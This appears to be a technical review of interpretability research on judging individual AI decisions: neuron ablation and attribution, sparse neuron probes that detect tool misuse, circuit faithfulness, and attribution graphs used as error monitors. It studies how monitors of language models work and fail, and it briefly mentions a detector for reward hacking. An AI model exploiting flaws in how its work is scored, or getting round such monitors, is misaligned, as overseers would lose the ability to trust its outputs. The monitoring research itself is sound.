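
Ablation takes one extra run of the network for each neuron. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba, has 350,208 MLP neurons, so measuring them all for one token would take 350,208 extra runs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from gradients. Let m be some measure of the output, a the neuron's activation and ∂m/∂a the slope of m as a changes. The score

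a × ∂m/∂a

estimates how far m would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming that the slope stayed the same along the way. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all neurons at once.

The slope often changes as the activation changes. If m = ReLU(3a − 4) and a = 2, the slope is 3 and the score is 2 × 3 = 6, but setting a to zero lowers m only from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope between zero and the actual activation. Here the slope is 0 until a reaches 4/3 and 3 from there on, so the average is 1 and the score is 2, which equals the drop in m.

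Conductance is a related score that moves the whole input, instead of one activation, from a neutral baseline such as a black image to the actual input. At each small step it multiplies the slope by the change in the neuron's activation, and it adds up the results:

conductance of a neuron = ∫ (∂m/∂a) da, along the path from the baseline to the input.

If all information passes through one layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to the total change in the output.

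Each of these scores is computed on one input, and researchers then usually sum or average the scores over many inputs. For example, Arora and colleagues scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on 300 pairs of sentences for each type of subject-verb agreement. Instead of integrated gradients, they used a method that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed at their values on the current input and needs only one backward pass. They then averaged each neuron's scores and kept the neurons with the highest averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly on new sentences.

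"Almost perfectly" also describes an average here. Arora and colleagues divide the circuit's average preference for the right verb by the full model's, after subtracting from each the preference that remains when everything is ablated. A circuit can therefore make up for failing on some sentences by favouring the right verb too strongly in others. Arora and colleagues note that the relevant neurons may differ between inputs, but they average each neuron's scores across inputs, which produces one list for the whole task.

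### Selective neurons and the classes that need them

A debate that began in 2018 shows how much an average can hide. Earlier research on image networks had drawn attention to neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs or buses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on these neurons more than on others. They defined a neuron's class selectivity as

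selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded the loss on test images. In an MLP trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the loss after removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, they removed whole feature maps (each the output of one pattern detector applied across the image). There the correlation was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective feature maps tended to increase the loss less.

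The same ablations were informative about whole networks. Morcos and colleagues removed more and more neurons in random order and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. Across 192 networks trained with different settings, this area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, so networks that withstand the loss of many neurons tend to be more accurate on new images. This measure could help someone choose between networks, but not judge a single decision.

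Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, then looked at classes separately. Their network recognised 365 kinds of scene, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop was the average of the 365 class drops, and the 23-point drop on youth hostels added only 23/365, or 0.06 points, to it.

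For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect a little, because accuracy on some class may drop by chance. However, the affected classes usually matched what the unit responded to. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. Removing more selective units caused larger drops in the worst-hit class, even though selectivity didn't predict the effect on overall accuracy.

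Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that removal can also help, since accuracy on some classes improved in a larger image network after 10 or 25 per cent of a layer's filters were removed.

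A class average doesn't show which images depend on a unit. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class, so a 15-point drop in accuracy means that about 30 more bedrooms were misclassified without the bed unit. Classifying a photograph that shows only a wardrobe and a window may not depend on the bed unit at all, even though the unit is important for bedrooms on average.

Pooling layers can also hide a relationship between selectivity and importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of small MLPs by selectivity and removed them cumulatively. When they ranked all layers together, they found little connection between selectivity and importance, as Morcos and colleagues had. Within a single layer of ReLU neurons, the more selective ones were more important. Typical selectivity differs so much between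 layers that pooling them hides this trend, an example of Simpson's paradox.

Ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective neurons, but not whether it had to develop them. To test that, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) added a term to the training loss that could raise or lower selectivity. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that examining selective neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how a network functions.

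Later experiments complicated this. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Leavitt and Morcos found that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network, and that lowering it made them more robust to natural distortions. In the 2023 paper's own experiments, selectivity mattered for learning early in training. A network's average selectivity is therefore related to the kinds of input it handles well, but these experiments did not use it to judge individual images.

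### When other neurons make up for the loss

A neuron can contribute to the output and still get an importance score of zero. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), and two neurons have activations a = b = 1. Removing either leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives each an importance of zero, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. Their activation-times-gradient scores are also zero, because a small change in either activation has no effect. Conductance does better here. If both activations rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the input moves away from the baseline, the output rises only during the first half of the path, and each neuron gets a score of 0.5.

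This is redundancy, where two active neurons do the same job. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively, and they cite experiments in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

In compensation, a second neuron becomes active only when the first is removed. Suppose neuron b has the activation ReLU(1 − a), and the output is a + b. When a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. Ablating a raises b to 1, so the output doesn't change. Someone who looked only at the active neurons on this input would see a and miss b, and someone who relied on ablation would conclude that a is irrelevant.

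In the stories about the girl and her mirror, removing a sufficient three-neuron circuit left most of the word's probability in place, which suggests that language models also have such backups. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied factual recall in ordinary language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They usually had to change many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer. These neurons generally represented ideas related to the fact, so the paths to an answer may be readable even when no single neuron is essential. But the experiment doesn't distinguish redundancy from compensation, since either would make a fact hard to remove.

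A neuron's low importance for one decision means only that the network could have made that decision without it, with all the other neurons still in place. Redundancy complicates ablation but can help a monitor, which may be able to read the same information in several places.

### Neurons that reveal tool misuse

The best evidence that a few neurons can support per-input monitoring comes from language models that use tools, such as search engines and code interpreters. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (August 2026), Ke, Yin and colleagues built detectors for three failures: calling a tool when none of the available ones applies, failing to call a tool the request requires, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. They used failures the models produced themselves, not errors inserted by hand.

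The method first selects neurons by their contribution. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation a, so the size of what it adds is

contribution = |a| × ‖v‖.

For each type of failure, Ke and colleagues averaged this quantity over failed responses and, separately, over correct ones. They took the top 3 per cent of all neurons by each average and combined the two sets. In Qwen3-4B, the combined sets contained between 11,126 and 15,736 of the 350,208 neurons.

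They then trained a linear probe on these neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The probe's inputs are the neurons' signed contributions, each divided by the size of the whole MLP's output. In Qwen3-4B, the detectors used 51 neurons for unneeded calls, 29 for missing calls and 330 for wrong arguments. The detectors for unneeded and missing calls read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The detector for wrong arguments reads the finished call before the tool runs.

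The table gives the AUROC on prompts that Ke and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Model | Unneeded call | Missing call | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.868 |

On Qwen3-4B, the sparse detectors also did slightly better than earlier detectors that read the full residual stream. They scored 0.994 against 0.978 for unneeded calls, and 0.886 against 0.869 and 0.856 for wrong arguments. On an earlier benchmark for detecting whether a request needs a tool, they scored 0.934 against 0.880. The sparse detectors used 23 to 627 times fewer inputs.

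Some of these scores make the task look easier than it would be in use. For unneeded and missing calls, Ke and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt and kept only prompts on which all eight failed or all eight were correct. This removed 22 of the 177 test prompts for unneeded calls on Qwen3-4B. Prompts on which a model sometimes fails and sometimes answers correctly are probably among the hardest to judge.

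Simple clues would also predict these errors better than chance. Qwen3-4B made an unneeded call on 53.4 per cent of the test prompts that offered no tool, but on only 1.1 per cent of those that offered an unsuitable one. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, a monitor that only checked whether the prompt offered a tool would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The calls with wrong arguments came from three public datasets, in which 10, 37 and 49 per cent of Qwen3-4B's calls were wrong. Knowing only which dataset a call came from would give an AUROC of about 0.71. The detectors beat both figures, but by less than they beat the 0.5 expected from chance. The main comparisons also leave out output confidence, so they don't show how much reading neurons improves on it.

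### Choosing neurons for a named failure

The selection step contributed little to these scores. When Ke and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons with the same number of random neurons from each layer, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.011. The information was spread so widely that almost any large enough set of neurons contained it.

Neurons that contributed heavily on average to correct responses also tended to contribute heavily to failed ones (the correlation was 0.946), so average contribution could hardly have picked out the failures. In Qwen3-4B, the 100 neurons that contributed most on average to unneeded calls and the 100 that contributed most to missing calls had 51 in common. When Ke and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their weights in a trained probe, the two lists shared only three.

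Naming the failure mattered because it provided labelled examples for training the probe. The probe could then give weight to neurons whose activations differ between right and wrong decisions, however small their average contribution. Repeating the training with a different random seed reproduced only 12 of the top 100 neurons for unneeded calls, 36 for missing calls and 61 for wrong arguments, so a person shouldn't read the list as the set of neurons that cause the failure.

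Keeping the sign of the activations helped detect wrong arguments. It raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.891 on Qwen3-8B, and gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.04 across models. If a neuron's activation is +2 on correct calls and −2 on wrong ones, its contribution has the same size in both cases, and only the sign distinguishes them.

A detector's performance also depends on where in the text it reads the network's activations. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before acting, a detector for unneeded calls had an average precision of only 0.083 at the end of the prompt, but 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Average precision is higher when a detector ranks rare failures above correct decisions. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning, so the earlier activations contained little information about it.

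Testing on new prompts shows whether a detector works on prompts other than the ones it was trained on. But the new prompts came from the same sources as the old ones, so the scores don't show how well the detectors would work with unfamiliar tools or users.

Ke and colleagues also used the detectors to prevent errors. When a detector predicted an unneeded or missing call, the system adjusted the model's activations. Averaged over the six models, the rate of unneeded calls fell from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent, and correct use of required tools rose from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. As a control on Qwen3-4B, they adjusted the same number of prompts but shuffled which ones were adjusted. Unneeded calls then fell from 27.1 to only 24.3 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent when the detectors chose the prompts, so most of the reduction on that model depended on identifying which decisions were at risk.

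Selecting neurons by contribution did matter for these adjustments. Adjustments built from the selected neurons usually reduced unneeded calls much more than those built from random neurons. So the neurons useful for changing a decision are not necessarily the ones a monitor needs for judging it.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

Ke and colleagues' detectors don't require anyone to know what a neuron means. In autumn 2026, other research suggested that most neurons may have a meaning people can describe. A neuron may do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not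 yet understood.

The essay argues that researchers misread the examples that first suggested single neurons combine unrelated functions. One well-known neuron in an old image network responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The 90 per cent figure comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits", and it depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included.

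Other researchers were sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), took all its measurements from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents studied neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's activations token by token and replaced the real values with the simulated ones. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73 per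 cent of the restorable damage from ablating it.

The first test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the judge only has to notice that the random passages are about something else, so passing the test doesn't show whether the neuron would also respond to Utah. The simulation is closer to what a monitor would need because it works on individual tokens and checks the effect on the model's predictions, but it still covers only strong activations.

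Plausible descriptions also need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon. Tigges and colleagues partly address this concern by including baselines with random directions.

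Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter at any one time. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This increase is again an average, so the loss may have risen much more on a few tokens.

A small share of a large model's neurons can also be a large number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, at five seconds each a person would need almost 400 hours to read the descriptions for one token in the largest model. Many decisions may depend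 on far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues' finding of 200 for verb agreement suggests, but someone must first identify them. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent claim directly.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is activated by seemingly unrelated texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

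This result concerns single cases, so it is more relevant to monitoring than a share of neurons. But Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' effects with a tool called the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that this tool averages over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The J-lens therefore shows what a neuron's output usually means, which may differ from its effect on a particular input.

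These measurements don't test whether readable neurons help anyone judge whether a decision is right. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest, using neurons to detect harmful text. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output. Without any labelled examples, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

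Readable neurons can therefore be useful for judging individual inputs, especially when nobody has labelled examples of the problem. Detecting harmful text differs from detecting mistakes, though, because harmful content can be recognised in the text, whereas a wrong answer may look just like a right one. The experiment also used selected neurons, so it doesn't show that a model with a higher share of readable neurons would be easier to monitor. Goodfire itself relied on trained probes when it built a detector for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

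## Low-rank and other simplified stand-ins: good on average, but on which inputs?

Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a network instead of interpreting the network's own neurons. The stand-in may be a circuit, a copy of the network that keeps only a few dimensions of its activations, or a new model built from features that people can read. Researchers check how often the stand-in gives the same output as the original. If it nearly always does, they tend to treat an explanation of it as an explanation of the network.

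A stand-in can agree with a network on almost every input and still differ from it on the inputs that matter most for monitoring. If a network is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, a stand-in that is always right would agree with it on the other 99 per cent and reproduce none of its errors.

### Keeping only a few dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested low-rank stand-ins for attention heads. An attention head computes two vectors for each position in a text, a query and a key. It scores each available position by multiplying the current position's query by that position's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Positions with higher scores get more attention.

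Friedman and colleagues collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training texts and used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the directions that account for most of their size. Their stand-in projects every key and query onto the first few of these directions before computing the attention scores, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Discarding even a small component can change where a head attends. Suppose the query is (3, 1) and two earlier positions have the keys (2, 0.5) and (2.1, 0). The full scores are 6.5 and 6.3, so the head attends more to the first position. If the stand-in keeps only the first coordinate, the scores are 6 and 6.3, and it attends more to the second.

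Friedman and colleagues first tested two-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, cutting the keys and queries to four dimensions almost never changed the prediction. On unfamiliar patterns, the original models were still nearly always right, but the four-dimensional versions often disagreed with them, so anyone relying on the simplified versions would have expected errors that the original models didn't make.

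Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite problem. It matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the stand-in did slightly better, so anyone relying on the stand-in would have missed some of the original's failures.

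An eight-dimensional version gives some support to the idea that low-rank structure can help with monitoring. Its overall pattern of errors on the deeply nested strings resembled the original's. At shallower positions in these strings, when the original chose the wrong bracket, both versions tended to attend to a bracket two levels above or below the right one. The stand-in therefore helps explain these mistakes and could show a person what kind to look for. But their error patterns diverged beyond depth 10, the limit in training, and at depths 11 and 12 the stand-in did poorly where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues did not use the low-rank versions to flag individual errors.

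They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the stand-ins agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Cutting one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. There was no clear gap for Java functions nested more deeply than those in training.

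These figures for code include only characters that the original model predicted correctly. They show that a stand-in can fail where the model succeeds, but not whether it reproduces the model's mistakes.

One likely cause is that the projection keeps the features that are strongest in the training texts and drops weakly represented ones, such as the hard fact in Lampinen and colleagues' small MLP. Including unusual inputs when choosing the directions might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the projection could still drop these features.

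### How much fidelity varies between prompts

A circuit is also a stand-in. One of the most studied circuits, from GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The original study measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Averaged over many prompts, this difference was 87 per cent as large in the circuit as in the full model.

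Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the recovered share for each prompt separately. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Averaging can hide such a spread. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the circuit's is 1 and 5. Both average 3, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the average, but it recovers 25 per cent on the first prompt and 250 per cent on the second. Miller and colleagues argue that when a circuit varies this much, its average partly reflects very high scores offsetting very low ones, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The average also depended heavily on the ablation method.

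Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". They measure how much a model's preference for singular over plural verbs changes when, for example, "books" in the prompt becomes "book", then divide the circuit's change by the full model's. The ratio becomes very large when the full model's change is close to zero. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the circuit recovers 1,100 per cent of the full model's change, although the two shifts differ by only 0.1.

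Their measurements fit this explanation. The most extreme ratios came from prompts where the full model's change was tiny, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The problem remained even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections missed the full model's change by about 27 per cent, while some larger circuits missed it by around 80 times its size.

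This is a good reason not to take the most extreme percentages literally, but it is less reassuring for monitoring. On these prompts, the model hardly responds to the word that should determine its answer, so a small gap may change which verb form scores higher. Wu and colleagues also found that the connections left out of a circuit hold a larger share of the total importance on such prompts.

They consider differences between sentence templates more serious. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one case, they used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

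Sparse training did not solve this. Wu and colleagues found that the weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues also used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more with each other in sparser models. But in the quotation-mark task, their overlap with circuits for other tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase does not clearly show that the models had merged the templates into one mechanism.

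Some apparent differences between templates may be noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated that the fidelity of one circuit can vary by a median of 5.6 percentage points between test sets of 200 prompts from the same source.

### A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a circuit that does well on average but badly on particular inputs, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They returned to the GPT-2 Small task and scored circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit counted as agreeing with the model only if it chose the same name, whether or not that name was correct.

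The table compares the circuit researchers found by hand with circuits found by three automatic methods. The automatic methods try to match the full model's output probabilities, including on prompts where the model is wrong. A fidelity of 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's.

| Circuit | Average fidelity | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
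|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

GPT-2 Small was wrong on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Because errors were so rare, the circuit found by hand could miss nearly 85 per cent of them and still agree with the model on about 98.8 per cent of prompts. Each time it missed an error, the circuit gave the right name, since there are only two possible answers. The circuit explains how the model does the task, but it is a poor way to predict the model's mistakes.

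The same failure could make the circuit useful as a monitor. The circuit and the full model would disagree on about 1,250 of the 100,000 prompts, and the full model would be wrong on about 750 of those. Flagging every disagreement would therefore catch 85 per cent of the full model's errors. This works because the circuit nearly always follows the rule that defines the right answer. But a short program that picks the name mentioned once would follow that rule perfectly, so the circuit adds nothing on this task. Zhang and colleagues did not test disagreement as a monitor, and on tasks where nobody knows the rule, a circuit might not be more accurate than the network.

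Circuits may agree with the model less often on its wrong answers partly because those decisions are close. A model's errors are often near-ties, which any small difference between circuit and model can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared wrong answers with right answers that had similar margins. On a set of science questions for Llama 3.1 8B, one small circuit agreed with 80.0 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.9 per cent of its wrong ones. It agreed with only 46.7 per cent of the right answers with matched margins, so the closeness of the decisions explained the gap here. On the GPT-2 task, the gap remained for every circuit even with matched margins.

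The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap either. Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 38 per cent of the science questions used to find the circuits, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. A few circuits had no such gap. In a task about documenting Python functions, one reproduced 69.4 per cent of a small model's errors and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers.

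Restoring some missing parts of the hand-found circuit let it reproduce most of the network's errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would help at particular positions in the text and added 63 head-position pairs. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With random additions of similar structure, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors.

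The restored parts also helped show why the model made these mistakes. Some of these parts carry information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the enlarged circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's errors. The original circuit could not have explained those errors because it left out this influence.

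### Graphs for a single prompt

Researchers build a new attribution graph for each prompt, which avoids one problem with averaged circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version developed at Anthropic. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model that imitates the outputs of a language model's MLPs using features that are often readable. They then substitute it for the MLPs to get a replacement model. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy cases but also errors.

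To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the replacement model's attention to the original's pattern and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of a link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

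The error nodes guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's, so a match doesn't show that the graph explains the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and estimated that it gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

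In one successful case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin", as well as a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model itself used the intermediate step.

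The method often fails when the important step happens in attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the adjusted replacement model predicts the effects of changing an activation. One layer later, its predictions were fairly similar to the original model's response, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

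Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained reader can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. They warn of a "very significant likelihood" of missing a computation that matters for safety.

### Features close to the cut-off

The graphs can also be unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied graphs between TopK sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers. These autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features, so a tiny change in scores can replace one feature with another.

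Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so the first two are active. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's value drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the set of active features fixed, so it predicts only that the second feature falls to 2.8.

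Across five public pairs of autoencoders, removing one active feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. On one pair, from the small language model Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts all the scores and then selects the top k again. This reduced the median error to 0.121. For a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, and so have no sudden jumps, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

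Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. In a test of subject-verb agreement, Li used both graphs to predict how an intervention would change the difference between the two verbs' logits. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features enter and leave the selection, the described change looks larger than the real one, and a change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Much of the instability is therefore in the description. A monitor that compared lists of active features could mistake this turnover for a meaningful change in the model's computation.

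Graphs can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoders with a different random seed. Using all of one seed's features, Li could reconstruct 85 per cent of another seed's graph, measured by squared size, but only 47 per cent using the active features alone. Most of the loss involved features just below the cut-off. Anthropic's transcoders use a threshold for each feature, which can also produce sudden jumps, but Li did not test them.

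Graphs for different prompts can still share a core set of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model builds the signals that linear probes read for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed in their peripheral features, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

### Using the stand-in's error as a flag

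A defender of stand-ins can reply that nobody has to trust them equally on every input, since researchers can measure the fit on each input and flag those where it is poor. For attribution graphs, one such measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens through features instead of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use scores of this kind to find prompts that their method handles badly.

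A poor fit does not necessarily mean a bad decision. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't be used to trace where the model's refusal came from. The error nodes were a correct sign that the prompt was unusual and the explanation unreliable, but the model had been right to refuse.

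Friedman and Song (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited single facts in Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and kept a transcoder trained on the unedited model. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including rephrased ones, but hardly changed on prompts about related, unedited facts. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for incomplete explanations, fell by only about 0.06 on prompts about the edited fact.

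The drop therefore identified the inputs on which the model had changed, and in this experiment the model's new answers were false. But Friedman and Song compared each prompt's score before and after the edit, and a monitor usually has only one score per prompt. They did not report how well a fixed threshold would separate edited facts from others. The transcoder also had no information about which answer was true, so an edit that corrected a false answer might lower the score just as much.

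Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that stand-ins can help flag errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a step was wrong from the size and shape of its graph, using properties such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected.

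They tested it on steps in arithmetic, true-or-false logic and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The table gives the AUROC. The third column shows the best result among ten other methods, including output confidence and probes on the model's activations.

| Type of problem | Graph classifier | Best other method | Output confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.619 | 0.542 |
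| True-or-false logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.549 | 0.559 |

This fully counts as per-input monitoring, and the graph classifier performed best on all three types of problem. The transcoders' limit on active features was the same for right and wrong steps, so the useful information came from how the graphs differed between steps. The classifier also received the output's probability and entropy, so not all of its score comes from the graph, although neither did well alone.

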